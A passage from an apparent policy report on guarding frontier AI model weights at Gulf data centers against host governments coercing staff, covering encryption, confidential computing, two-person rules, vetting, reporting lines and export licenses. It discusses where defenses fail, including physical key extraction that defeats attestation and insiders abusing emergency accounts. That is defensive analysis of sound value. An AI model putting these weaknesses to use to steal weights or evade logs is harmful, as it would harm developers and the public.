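A verified case of a Gulf official threatening a technology worker to gain access to an employer's systems should raise the estimate sharply, even if it happened at another company. It would show that the government was willing to use this kind of coercion, which is the most important unknown. An arrest over a social media post should move the estimate much less, because both states already make such arrests for other reasons.

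The continued absence of public cases should lower the estimate only a little. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a government already coerces data center staff, and a 20 percent chance that such coercion would become public within a few years. If no case appears in that time, the 10 percent should fall only to about 8 percent. If coercion had a 90 percent chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall to about 1 percent. A safe way for workers to report threats would raise the chance of exposure, so an absence of reports would be stronger evidence against coercion.

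Permit delays can be evidence of coercion when they affect the staff with the most access. If 5 percent of renewals normally run late, the chance that at least three of four administrators' renewals would be late by coincidence is about 1 in 2,000. But the delays may have a common cause, such as a diplomatic dispute with the administrators' home country. The operator should therefore compare the administrators with colleagues of the same nationality who have no useful access, such as accountants. If the accountants' permits arrive on time and the administrators' don't, coercion is more likely.

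The estimate should also change when the site's contents or the state's incentives change. The state has more to gain from coercing staff when a frontier model arrives at the site, or when a developer cuts off government accounts that had access to one. It would have less to lose if its relations with Washington broke down. If the operator removed the frontier weights from the site, the estimate for weight theft there would fall to almost zero.

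## Limiting what one coerced worker can do

An operator can't control whether a Gulf government pressures its staff, but it can limit how much any one employee could hand over. The best option is to keep whatever the state wants, such as model weights, outside the country. If that isn't possible, the operator can make the weights harder to take. It should rely on detecting theft only as a last resort.

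### Keeping the most valuable weights elsewhere

A developer could run its newest model in Texas or Frankfurt and send only the answers to users in the Gulf. The Abu Dhabi site would run older models, openly released ones and customers' own software. No worker there, not even an administrator with full rights, could copy the newest model, because it wouldn't be stored on site.

Users would notice little difference, because a signal takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel from the Gulf to Western Europe and back, while an answer takes several seconds to appear. The political and commercial drawbacks are larger. Emirati agencies would have to send their questions abroad, and the UAE would be hosting some of the world's most expensive chips without the models it wanted them for. A compromise is to send each model to the Gulf only after its successor has come out, so that a thief would get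 a model that is already losing value.

The policy is most likely to fail through exceptions. For example, an engineer might copy the new model to Abu Dhabi to handle a surge in demand and forget to delete it. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each full copy of the weights and fix the number of copies in advance.

### Encryption with the keys abroad

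If a model has to run at the site, the developer can encrypt the model file and keep the keys in another country. For example, a server in Abu Dhabi could request a key from a service in the United States when it starts up. The service would check that the server is on an approved list, then send a key that is kept only in the server's working memory. A technician who took a drive out of the building would have only encrypted data.

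Keeping the drives' decryption keys abroad mainly constrains the server and drive technicians, along with any guard or cleaner who might carry a drive out for somebody else. It causes little trouble while the connection to the key service works. If a missile or a damaged undersea cable cuts that connection, running machines can continue, but machines that lose power can't restart. A second key service in a third country, reached by a different cable, would reduce this risk. The host state may still object, because whoever holds the keys can switch off the model.

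Encrypting the file that stores a model's weights doesn't protect them once the model is running, because the chips can't calculate with encrypted numbers. The server has to hold an unencrypted copy, and an administrator who controls the server's ordinary software could read it.

### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted while a program is using it. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the server's operating software never receives, and Nvidia's recent chips also encrypt the links between processors. Before releasing the model's key, the developer can check a signed report from the hardware that identifies the loaded software, and can withhold the key if someone has changed that software. This check is called attestation.

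This gives good protection against a coerced platform administrator. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, the computer operator and the chipmaker would have to collude to break the guarantee. The protected program also has to be safe, or an administrator could ask it for the weights. RAND therefore recommends running only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

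This protection no longer slows processors much if it is configured well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with the protection on and off, on one server with eight chips. Well-configured systems ran about 1 to 3 percent slower when answering users and 10 to 13 percent slower when training a model. Poorly configured systems ran 30 to 40 percent slower. If the 3 percent figure held for a site with 70,000 processors, the operator would lose the output of about 2,100 of them. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection would stop an attacker.

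Confidential computing may not stop an attacker with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. They could then defeat Nvidia's attestation too. A developer abroad might therefore receive a valid-looking attestation report from a compromised machine and send it the decryption key.

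Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the Xeon 6 family among the affected processors, and Asad and Grunseid's test server used a Xeon 6. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers have favored speed over resistance to physical attack, so customers have to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware.

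Designers usually consider it reasonable to trust the people who install the hardware. *C8s* (2026) describes a system for running protected programs across many machines without trusting the cloud company's privileged staff, but it assumes that whoever installs and cables the servers won't attack the chips. In Abu Dhabi, that person may be a technician whose residence permit is up for renewal, which the state could use as leverage.

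Another proposal would let customers check where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that attestation doesn't reveal who has physical access to a server, and proposes adding a second signature from the cloud provider to prove that the machine sits in the provider's own data center. It assumes that the provider will protect the machine because its reputation depends on it. This helps a customer who fears that someone has moved the server to a private workshop, but not a developer worried about the data center itself.

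Confidential computing therefore limits the four platform administrators at the 148-person site much more than it limits the 20 technicians who open the servers. RAND suggested going further by sealing the weights inside a tamperproof device that could run the model but never output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no working example.

### Administration from abroad

The developer can also move the administrators' jobs out of the country. Engineers in California or London would update the software and restart failed programs over a secure connection. Staff on site would replace parts and run the power and cooling, but none of them would have an account with access to the weights.

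The operator would need enough engineers abroad to cover the Abu Dhabi site around the clock, and repairs would take longer whenever the connection failed. Remote access also gives hackers a way in from anywhere. Living abroad only partly protects an administrator whose parents live in Dubai or who often visits the site.

Capping how much data can leave through the administrators' connection would limit the damage if one of them gave in to coercion. RAND gives the example of a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. RAND warns that a stolen model could still be usable with only four bits per weight, which would shrink a two-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes. Copying 500 gigabytes at that rate would take more than 140 years. Even if a tenth of the file were enough to be dangerous, copying it would take 14 years.

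The same limit wouldn't work on the connection that serves users. If each of the site's 70,000 processors produced 1,000 characters of text a second, the site would legitimately send out 70 megabytes a second, which would match the size of the 500-gigabyte file in about two hours. An operator would instead have to inspect this traffic for data that doesn't look like ordinary answers. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful, and others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both views could be right if the experts had different connections in mind.

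### Access that expires

Local staff will still need some powerful accounts, for example to repair a network switch. The operator can keep these accounts disabled by default. A network engineer who needs one files a request that names the machine and the task, and a colleague approves it for perhaps two hours. When the time runs out, the system disables the account again.

Engineers tend to dislike needing approval for access because it slows them down during an outage. Operators usually keep an emergency account for these cases, and a coerced worker could invent an emergency to use it. If approval lasts two hours, he could also wait for a genuine repair and do what the official coercing him wants in that time. Restricting each approval to a short list of commands limits what he can do.

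Expiring access also gives a worker a truthful excuse. If an official informally asks for a password, the worker can say that the password won't work without a colleague's approval. The excuse is more useful if the official already knows about the rule, so the operator should publicize the rule but keep the technical details private.

### Two approvers under different governments

Under a two-person rule, a sensitive act needs the approval or presence of two authorized people. An operator could apply it to copying weights, changing the software that protects them, issuing a badge for the machine hall or using an emergency account. RAND insists that nobody should be able to bypass the rule. At its higher security levels, it also adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect. The delay gives colleagues a chance to object and a coerced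 worker time to report what he has done.

The protection depends on whether the same threat can reach both approvers. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of giving in during a year, though nobody has measured the rate.

- If the two are independent, the chance that both give in is 2% × 2%, or 0.04 percent.
- If one state can press both, and the second gives in half the time once the first has, the chance is 2% × 50%, or 1 percent.

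The second result is 25 times higher, although each approver's own chance of giving in during a year is the same. It would arise if the state had a 4 percent chance of trying to coerce the approvers in a given year and each approver then had a 50 percent chance of giving in.

The two approvers should therefore live under different governments. One can work in Abu Dhabi, but the other should live in a country where the UAE can't arrest him or cancel his permit, and should have no close family in the Gulf. The software has to require one approval from each country, because if it accepts any two approvals, the UAE can coerce two people in Abu Dhabi.

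The risk also grows with the number of people authorized to approve. An operator that wants someone available at all hours might authorize ten people and accept any two of them. Even if all ten were independent, the chance that at least two would give in during a year is about 1.6 percent, which is higher than with two approvers under one state. A shorter list is safer but means waking people up at night.

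The second approver can fail without being coerced. If a coerced engineer disguised a harmful change as a routine repair and an honest colleague missed it one time in ten, the yearly chance of failure would be 2% × 10%, or 0.2%, five times the chance of both being coerced independently. The company's leaders could also order both people to approve a harmful change, perhaps after a government had threatened local employees, as Russia reportedly threatened Google's.

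In the machine halls, the rule usually means working in pairs, but both workers are inside the UAE, so the state can pressure both. The operator can add a third person abroad who watches the repair on live video and must approve it before the server gets its key again. That person would need a clear view and enough knowledge to tell whether a part is really a replacement power supply.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

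Microsoft's work for the Pentagon is the best-documented example of supervision by someone who lacked that knowledge. In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department required people handling its sensitive data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. To comply, Microsoft put less skilled Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts," between the engineers and the systems.

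When an engineer in China opened a support request, an escort in the United States took it and joined the engineer on a video call. The engineer described the job and sent computer commands, which the escort pasted into the Pentagon's system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month. The contractor's job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as "highly preferred."

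One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not know if a file labeled as a repair did something harmful. But he said the arrangement at least provided "a recording and a witness," and that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

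Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that it trained the escorts, and that a separate internal process reviewed requests. A former vice president, Pradeep Nair, said that logs and other controls kept the risk minimal. The Pentagon's IT agency told ProPublica that the foreign experts only advised authorized administrators. But if an administrator can't judge the advice, the expert can mostly use the administrator's access through him.

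The case is evidence that the supervisors would have struggled to notice an attack, but ProPublica found no proof that any of these engineers had attacked the Pentagon. In August, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, but a copy of its security plan that ProPublica obtained didn't mention foreign engineers.

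Cost explains much of the design. Indy Crowley, who presented the idea to federal officials for Microsoft, told ProPublica that hiring Americans to do the work directly would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive. Federal guidance on maintenance in government offices already called for escorts to be technically qualified. A data center operator will also be tempted to save money by appointing a second person who formally satisfies the rule but lacks the technical skill.

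Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work in July 2025. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon then required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they supervise, and cloud companies to log who gave and who entered each command. A law signed that December went further. ProPublica describes it as barring anyone based in China or another adversarial country, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes it as barring those countries' citizens. A rule meant to prevent coercion should cover location as well as citizenship, since an American engineer in Shanghai is within reach of the Chinese police.

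At a Gulf site, a skilled engineer abroad would often supervise a local technician, the reverse of the Pentagon case. This arrangement is better because the supervisor is under less pressure and knows more than the technician. The Pentagon case is a more relevant warning for an operator that lets the landlord's specialists into a machine hall escorted by a junior employee.

### Records that local staff can't alter

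A coerced worker may be able to delete the evidence if the logs stay in the building. The operator should send each record abroad within seconds, to a system where anyone adding new entries can't edit old ones. For its higher security levels, RAND suggests enforcing this with hardware that passes data in only one direction. The records should cover badges, doors and cameras as well as account activity, because they most constrain the eight security staff and eight managers, who could otherwise hide an intruder's visit.

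Storing logs costs little compared with paying people to read them. Twitter logged Ali Alzabarah's lookups for months without acting on them. Copying a large model out of the site takes hours, so an automatic alarm that cuts the connection within minutes would keep most of the file from leaving. A monthly review of the logs would come too late to stop the theft and could only establish when it had happened.

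A worker may also try to stop the records from reaching the team abroad, so the team should treat it as an alarm if records suddenly stop arriving. It should also compare records that ought to agree. If a door sensor registers an opening and no badge scan matches it, a guard may have let someone in by hand.

RAND also lists decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has a reason to open. Many experts consider decoys ineffective, and a coerced insider who knows the real system may recognize one. But a decoy costs little and rarely causes a false alarm.

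### Tampering, drives and spare parts

Someone can also plant a device before the machines arrive or during a repair. To detect this, the operator can put numbered seals on the servers and photograph their insides on arrival, then check the seals and compare the insides with the photographs at later inspections. It can also check the software against a protected reference copy. These measures constrain construction crews, cleaners and server technicians. RAND recommends monthly sweeps for unauthorized devices at Security Level 3 (SL3) and frequent, meticulous inspections, such as weekly ones, at SL5.

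Inspecting every machine weekly would be a mistake at a large site, because the operator would need far more inspectors than it now has technicians, and each would have a reason to open servers. If each server holds eight processors, as Asad and Grunseid's did, 70,000 processors fill 8,750 servers. At ten minutes per server, the inspections would take about 1,460 hours a week, enough work for 30 people, or 60 if they work in pairs.

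A cheaper option is for two people to inspect a random 5 percent of the servers each week. A tampered server would have a 19 percent chance of being inspected within four weeks and a 93 percent chance within a year. The team abroad should choose the servers and announce them at the last minute, so that a coerced inspector can't avoid a tampered one. These checks are more likely to catch a permanent implant than one removed after a single night, and an inspector may not recognize a device built to look like an ordinary part.

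Drives and spare parts need their own controls because they give people a routine reason to carry equipment in and out. At 40 repairs a day, the site would handle about 14,600 a year. The operator can record every serial number, lock the storeroom with two keys, and destroy failed drives on site in front of a witness from another team. If it destroys the drives, it has to buy replacements for those the manufacturer might otherwise have repaired or credited.

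If the drives are encrypted, a part coming in may be more dangerous than one going out. The operator can buy from several suppliers, ship parts under seal, and let someone abroad choose at random which spare goes into which machine. None of this stops customs officers from opening a shipment, which they can do legally and without the state having to threaten any of the operator's staff.

### When the host controls the building

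A G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built its data-center safeguards to meet and exceed export-license conditions (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). According to the article, G42 encrypts data, screens workers and visitors, excludes Chinese nationals, and keeps computing equipment physically separate from cameras and cooling systems.

These measures address China and outside hackers. Semafor also reports that G42 monitors its data centers closely enough to spot unusual computing activity in real time. That could reassure Washington that nobody is misusing the chips, but it also gives a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser a detailed view of its customers' work. An operator worried about the host state would have to limit what the landlord can measure, though the landlord could still learn something from each hall's power use.

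The state could also send its own specialists into the machine hall. If the guards admit them and the security staff ignore the alarm, they can work on a server with better tools than a university laboratory has. The operator can set servers to shut down and erase their keys if someone opens the case or cuts the server's connection to systems abroad. The host could trigger these shutdowns with a few power cuts and call them accidents. After repeated outages, customers would press the operator to make the system less sensitive. Outages caused by Iranian strikes would have the same effect.

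Even with perfect encryption, the host could still shut the site down, hold the chips, or record who visits, and it would need little help from the operator's staff.

Moving the four administrators abroad would also reduce the estimated risk of stolen weights less than an operator might hope. It would remove most of the 1.7 percent five-year risk that came from their accounts, but the 28 server technicians and network engineers would still be there. There might be a 10 percent chance that the state tries to coerce them and, if it does, a 95 percent chance that at least one gives in. If one physical attempt in 20 then yields a usable copy, the remaining risk would be 10% × 95% × 5%, or about 0.5 percent. If one in five does, it would be 1.9 percent, more than the move would remove.

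Nobody outside the intelligence services knows which success rate is more accurate, and the 2025 research gives little reason to assume the lower one. A developer that couldn't accept the higher rate would have to keep that model out of the Gulf.

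## Recruiting, posting and protecting staff

If a developer keeps a valuable model in the Gulf, somebody has to hire the people who look after it, decide how long they stay, and respond if an official approaches one of them. Much of the public advice on these decisions comes from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a government body that helps companies guard against spying and sabotage, and from its predecessor, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI). They wrote mainly for British employers, who, unlike operators in the Gulf, can usually assume that the police are on their side.

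### Vetting when the state holds the records

NPSA's *Employment Screening* (2023) recommends matching the depth of vetting to the job. For a low-risk job, the employer confirms the applicant's identity and right to work and asks him to declare any criminal record. For a high-risk job, it also checks his criminal record, qualifications, references, finances and public online activity. At the 148-person site, 48 people would need the full checks: the administrators, server technicians, network engineers, security staff and managers.

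In the Gulf, some of these checks depend on the host state. The police in the UAE issue criminal-record certificates, so they could give a clean one to someone an intelligence officer had recruited or delay one for a candidate the state didn't want. They also learn from each request whom the operator plans to hire. The operator can hide which jobs are sensitive by requesting certificates for everyone, including accountants. It can check foreign degrees and past jobs directly with the universities and employers.

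Hiring a screening company may not help, because the company may pass the work to a local firm that the state licenses. NPSA advises employers to ask how a screening company works in countries where it has no office.

If an employer can't complete a background check, it can reject the applicant or hire him with restricted access. CPNI's *Personnel Security in Offshore Centres* (2014) recommends tying access closely to the job, especially when the employer can't verify much about a person's background. The paper covers 14 countries, listed in NPSA's *Remote and Overseas Working* (2023), but none is in the Gulf, so an operator there needs a local lawyer to say which checks are legal.

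Even with perfect records, vetting wouldn't reveal who will give in to a threat years later. NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) cites a study in which employees who had joined with no malicious intent committed three-quarters of the insider acts. Vetting is more useful against impostors and candidates the state has planted.

The most likely failure is that a labor supplier sends an unvetted substitute. NPSA says contractors should pass the same checks as employees with the same access, and that the employer should be able to audit the supplier and fine it for skipping checks. The operator can spot substitutes by comparing each day's badge records with its list of vetted people.

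### Access according to exposure

The operator can ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about how exposed they are to pressure:

- Could you leave the country tomorrow and keep your job and home?
- Do any close relatives live there or depend on a visa there?
- Do you have debts, a court case or military duties there?

By this test, an American with a mortgage in Dubai and two children in school there is more exposed than an Indian engineer on a two-month posting whose family lives in Bangalore. A highly exposed person can still work at the site, for example by repairing servers while a colleague abroad approves each job. But an account that can copy model weights should go to somebody who lives elsewhere.

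An intelligence service that obtained the answers would also learn whom to threaten. The operator should therefore ask only the 48 people in sensitive jobs, store their answers abroad, and tell local managers only the result, such as "needs remote approval." CPNI accepts that an overseas site may have to recruit some of its security and personnel staff locally. If the access log shows that one of these local recruits has opened the answers, the operator should find out why.

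People's exposure changes when they marry, borrow money or buy a home. If all 48 people go a year without reporting a change, they have probably stopped updating their answers.

### What discrimination law allows

Questions about exposure affect some nationalities more than others, since nearly every Emirati has close relatives in the UAE. An operator therefore needs to know what the law allows before using the answers.

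In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991 it has also protected American citizens who work abroad for American companies or for foreign companies under American control. It doesn't protect foreigners working abroad. If an American operator refused to post an American citizen to Abu Dhabi because of his Chinese ancestry, he could sue under Title VII, but an Indian citizen whom it refused to hire in Abu Dhabi because of his ancestry generally could not.

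Jobs that the operator moves to California fall fully under American law, whatever the applicant's citizenship. American immigration law generally bars an employer there from restricting a job to citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires the restriction. Under Title VII, even a neutral rule can be illegal if it mostly excludes one group and the employer can't show that the job requires the rule. The operator should therefore record why each restricted job needs the restriction and which other safeguards it considered.

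The UAE's 2021 labor law prohibits discrimination based on race, color, sex, religion, national or social origin, or disability, but exempts measures that promote the employment of Emiratis. Saudi labor law also restricts discrimination. An operator that barred all Emiratis from its machine halls could break the UAE law and anger the ministry that issues its work permits.

The safest approach legally is to restrict where people do a job rather than who may apply for it. The operator can require everyone with an account that can copy model weights to live outside the Gulf, then consider Emirati applicants on the same terms as anyone else. It should also compare access decisions by nationality each year. If an Emirati and a foreigner gave similar answers about their exposure to host-state pressure but only the foreigner got access, a manager may be judging by nationality instead of by those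 answers.

### The dispute over Chinese engineers

American officials have focused more on pressure from China than on pressure from the UAE. The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised* reports that two people familiar with the Abu Dhabi campus told Reuters in June 2025 that US controls would probably ban Chinese technology there and restrict the employment of Chinese nationals. Washington had not yet settled the conditions, and the UAE could still ask for changes.

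The claim got stronger as other outlets repeated it. *Middle East Stargate project reportedly faces US pressure to ban Chinese engineers*, by Chang and Hsiao, uses "ban" in its headline, although Reuters' sources had spoken of restricting employment. G42, the landlord, has said that it excludes Chinese nationals from its data centers, but its policy doesn't establish what Washington required.

Supporters of a restriction can point out that Beijing has power over Chinese engineers' relatives in China and can require its citizens to assist its intelligence services. US export rules also treat giving a foreign citizen certain controlled technical information as an export to his country, so an employer may need a license before a Chinese engineer can do the job.

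Citizenship is a poor test of exposure to state pressure. A ban on Chinese citizens would exclude an engineer who has lived in Canada for 20 years and has no close family in China, but admit a Canadian whose parents live in Shanghai. It would also do nothing about Emirati pressure on the remaining staff.

Export licenses could have required a restriction on staff until the July 2026 rule ended them for chip shipments to the UAE. Just Security points out that the rule also removed limits on China's remote access to data centers there. Keeping Chinese engineers out of a data center would offer little protection if a Chinese customer could rent the same machines remotely.

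### Posted workers and resident hires

The operator can post staff from abroad for a limited time or hire people who live in the country.

| | Posted worker | Resident hire |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Can accept removal, but fears an exit ban | May lose a home and a family's visas, or have relatives who can't leave |
| Cost | Flights, housing and extra pay, and perhaps two people for each post | Usually lower, though some contracts include housing and school fees |
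| Skill | Knows the company's systems from other sites | Knows the building and suppliers, but may need training on the systems |
| Continuity | Leaves every few months | May stay for years, so colleagues can notice changes |

Frequent rotation also gives more people access. If each of four resident administrators has a 10 percent chance of giving in to a threat, the chance that at least one does is 34 percent. If eight posted administrators take turns and each has the same 10 percent chance, the overall chance is 57 percent (1 − 0.9⁸). To match the residents' 34 percent, posting would have to cut each person's chance to about 5 percent (1 − 0.95⁸ is about 34 percent). Posting may do that against threats of removal, but probably not against exit bans.

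The operator should therefore save rotation for people with rare skills and useful access, and hire residents for most other jobs. Saudi Arabia's quotas also limit how many engineering and technician jobs foreigners can fill.

Posted staff need a briefing before they go. UK Government Security's *Overseas travel* tells officials to contact their security team at least a week before a trip, check that their insurance covers the whole trip, and note the emergency number and nearest consulate. ODNI (2024), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, recommends debriefing staff about suspicious activity after foreign travel. A posted worker may find it easier to mention an official's odd request once he is home.

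Some postings gradually turn into residence in practice, as managers keep extending a good engineer's stay until he has a lease, a car loan and a partner in Abu Dhabi. The operator can catch this by counting the nights each posted worker spends in the country and reassessing the worker's exposure to host-state pressure when the count passes a limit, such as 120 a year.

### Posting people with or without families

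If a posted worker's family stays in Texas, an official can't delay a spouse's visa or a child's school registration.

Unaccompanied postings also have drawbacks. Long separations strain marriages, and people who dislike them tend to leave, taking their experience with them. NPSA lists loneliness among the security concerns of remote work, and a technician living alone in a company apartment may be lonely too. That might make it easier for someone to befriend him and later ask for a favor.

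A sensible compromise is to limit unaccompanied postings to about two months for staff whose access would be useful to the host state, and to let others bring their families. The operator should base the rule on the job and not favor single applicants over married ones. If experienced staff start turning down the postings or resigning soon after them, the stays are too long or the pay is too low.

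### A reporting line that a frightened worker would use

NPSA's *Guidance For Organisations* (2024) warns that staff under threat may be coerced into harming their employer, and lists a state's intimidation of friends or family as a warning sign. Often only the worker can tell the employer about the intimidation, and he will stay silent if he thinks that he would lose his job for reporting it or that the official behind it would find out.

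A worker pressured by the host state would normally tell his manager first. At a Gulf site the manager may face the same pressure, so the worker needs a contact in another country who can act without asking anyone locally. NPSA recommends that hotlines run day and night, with trained staff who are independent of the investigators. It also warns that some governments can access personal data on local servers, so an employer can't guarantee confidentiality. The operator should keep reports abroad, and a worker should avoid using his work phone or writing down details until he is somewhere safer.

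The same line should handle questions about debt, illness and visas, so that if an official notices a technician's call, the technician can plausibly say he was asking about a loan.

The operator should promise not to punish anyone for reporting a threat, even someone who has already done a small favor for an official. Otherwise the official can use that favor to extract another. The promise can't protect the worker from prosecution. A lawyer should also check in advance whether local law would forbid the worker to disclose a formal order. NPSA also wants penalties for malicious reports, but these should apply only to deliberate lies, because a worker who suspects a threat may have no proof.

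When a worker reports that an official has threatened him, the operator should remove his access immediately so that he can't do what the official wants. But the official may guess that the worker lost access because he reported the threat. Random suspensions would provide less cover than they seem to. Suppose half of threatened workers report and always lose access, while one in ten of those who don't report loses it by chance that week. The official could then infer a 91 percent probability that a threatened worker who lost access had reported, or 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1).

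A quieter method is to leave the worker's ordinary login working while an approver abroad refuses every sensitive request. At a site where such refusals are common, the worker can truthfully tell the official that the request failed.

An employee under pressure from an official may need help for his relatives before the official loses patience. The operator can offer them flights, temporary housing, school fees and a lawyer, and keep paying the employee if he has to leave. It can do much less for an Emirati or Saudi employee whose parents and siblings live in the country, and it should admit this to him because he will know it anyway.

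If no one calls the line, workers may have nothing to report, or they may not trust it. NPSA also describes "threat fatigue," in which people grow complacent because a threat hasn't yet led to harm. The operator can test the line by having staff call and pretend to be in trouble. The system needs fixing if the local office learns who called or if a sensitive account still works an hour later.

### The first 72 hours after an arrest or exit ban

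The operator may first learn of an arrest when someone misses a shift. It should suspend the access of anyone in the 48 sensitive jobs who is absent and can't be reached within two hours. If each of them had one such absence a year, the operator would suspend about one person a week, mostly because of illness or a dead phone. That is manageable if it restores access quickly after the worker has a video call with someone who knows them.

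The company needs to assign responsibilities before an incident occurs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises companies to identify critical assets and set up reporting routes while planning an insider threat team, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. The following timetable is one way to apply this advice to a Gulf site.

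| Time after the alert | Action | How it could go wrong | How the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Disable his accounts, badge and approval rights, and block his devices | A maintenance account still works | A colleague abroad tests every account on a prepared list |
| Hours 1–6 | Hire a lawyer, call the family and notify the consulate of his country | The lawyer also represents the landlord or a ministry | The lawyer won't confirm in writing that he has no conflict |
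| Hours 6–24 | Change shared passwords and review his past activity | The review covers only the past few days | The review's start date is later than his last trip, permit renewal or reserve recall |
| Hours 24–48 | Give the family money and check their visas and housing | Payroll treats his absence as misconduct and stops his pay | The family's contact checks that the money arrived |
| Hours 48–72 | Interview colleagues abroad, tell affected customers and decide whether others should leave | The operator treats it as one man's problem | Several people with similar access report delays or summonses |

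The review should include every action he approved for someone else, because he may have been coerced into letting a harmful change through. If the police have taken his laptop, the operator should cut off its access but take legal advice before erasing it, since a prosecutor might treat the erasure as destroying evidence.

Before each worker starts, the operator should ask him whom to contact if he is detained and whether those contacts may publicize his case. Otherwise his government may cite his lack of consent to explain why it did not act, as Britain did in Matthew Hedges's case. Telling the consulate early also lets it start asking for access to him.

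Detainees in the UAE must normally be brought before a prosecutor within 48 hours. If the lawyer still can't find the detained employee by then, the operator should prepare for a state-security case that may last months. The operator should keep him employed, because dismissing him could endanger his family's residence permits.

An exit ban can be harder to handle because the worker can still come to work. The operator should remove his sensitive access but keep paying him and give him some useful duties. If the ban is over a small debt, the operator can lend him the money. If the ban remains after he has paid, that suggests somebody wants more than repayment.

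### When foreign staff leave and local staff remain

*From missiles to malware* (Hancock, 2026) reports that AWS moved customers' work from its Gulf sites to other regions after the drone strikes of March 2026, and that daily attempted cyberattacks in the UAE rose from about 200,000 to as many as 700,000 in the months after the strikes. Defenders can therefore face more attacks just as a war makes it harder to staff a site.

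Neither Hancock nor Just Security reports how many foreign technicians left these sites or who kept them running. Just Security reports that in wartime Israel, many employees sought to relocate and only "local human capital" offset the difficulty of recruiting. It describes the UAE as far more exposed because its workers are mostly migrants.

At the 148-person site, 20 technicians working in pairs handle 40 repairs a day. If ten posted technicians flew home, the ten who remained could keep up only by working alone, which would break the two-person rule when the host state's forces had the most reason to be on site. Those who stayed would probably include citizens, residents with families, and contract workers who couldn't afford to leave, and the state could put pressure on many of them.

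Keeping repair staff in pairs would disrupt the site less than managers might fear. Five pairs could do 20 repairs a day, leaving 600 undone after a month. Even if each fault disabled a separate server, the backlog would disable about 7 percent of the site's 8,750 servers. The operator should accept the backlog and, if it can no longer staff the pairs, withdraw the keys that unlock the most valuable models.

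Local staff make this slower schedule possible, and without them the site might have to close. A policy that keeps citizens in minor jobs during peacetime could therefore leave nobody who knows how to run the site in a war. The operator should train local staff in advance and explain that any wartime limits on access apply to everyone.

The main danger is that emergency access is never withdrawn. A local engineer might take over an absent colleague's account in March and still have it in September. The operator should give each emergency permission an end date and compare the accounts in use with the peacetime list every week.

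### When someone leaves the company

Departures need as much care as recruitment. CISA revised its insider threat guide on September 9, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* says the new version covers the higher risk around forced or contentious departures.

NPSA says employers can leave someone's access unchanged during his notice period, reduce it, or send him home immediately. At a Gulf site, anyone in the 48 sensitive jobs should lose sensitive access when he gives or receives notice, even if he is leaving on good terms. Otherwise, an official who wanted to use that access would have a reason to press him before he left.

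A former employee may remain in the country for months while his permit runs out and his debts come due. Even without an account, he knows which alarms often fail and which colleagues are short of money. The operator can reduce the pressure on him by keeping him on the payroll until he and his family have left, and by helping him settle his local debts. It should also test former employees' badges and accounts every month. If one still works, the operator should review all its use since the employee left.

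## What licenses, contracts and treaties can require

An operator can relax its own staffing and access rules when they become expensive, so customers and governments may want commitments that someone outside the company can enforce. The United States has required the strictest such commitments in the Gulf. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, controls exports of advanced AI chips. It can attach conditions to export licenses that still bind the buyer after the chips arrive, including conditions on who may work near them.

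By default, export licenses restrict staff very little. *Issuance of licenses*, a section of BIS's regulations, lets a company licensed to receive controlled technology share it with its permanent foreign employees unless a license condition excludes people from particular countries. BIS doesn't publish individual licenses, so outsiders usually can't tell whether one restricts staff.

### The 2024 program for foreign data centers

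In October 2024 BIS invited foreign data centers to apply for advance approval, which would let them receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2024), an applicant had to submit a personnel security plan, explain which employees could enter the site or log in to its systems, and accept inspections by American officials. BIS could then set conditions, such as barring people who worked for "countries of concern" or for organizations on its trade blacklist.

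The host government had to give Washington assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. These could have included a promise not to press staff for access, but the rule doesn't mention one. BIS designed the program mainly to keep chips and computing power away from China and other adversaries.

Twice a year, each approved data center had to report its chips, its customers and how they used the machines, but not its employees. An operator could have moved all its administrators from California to Abu Dhabi without changing anything in these reports. It would have had to tell BIS about the move only if it counted as a "material or substantive change" to what the operator had said in its application.

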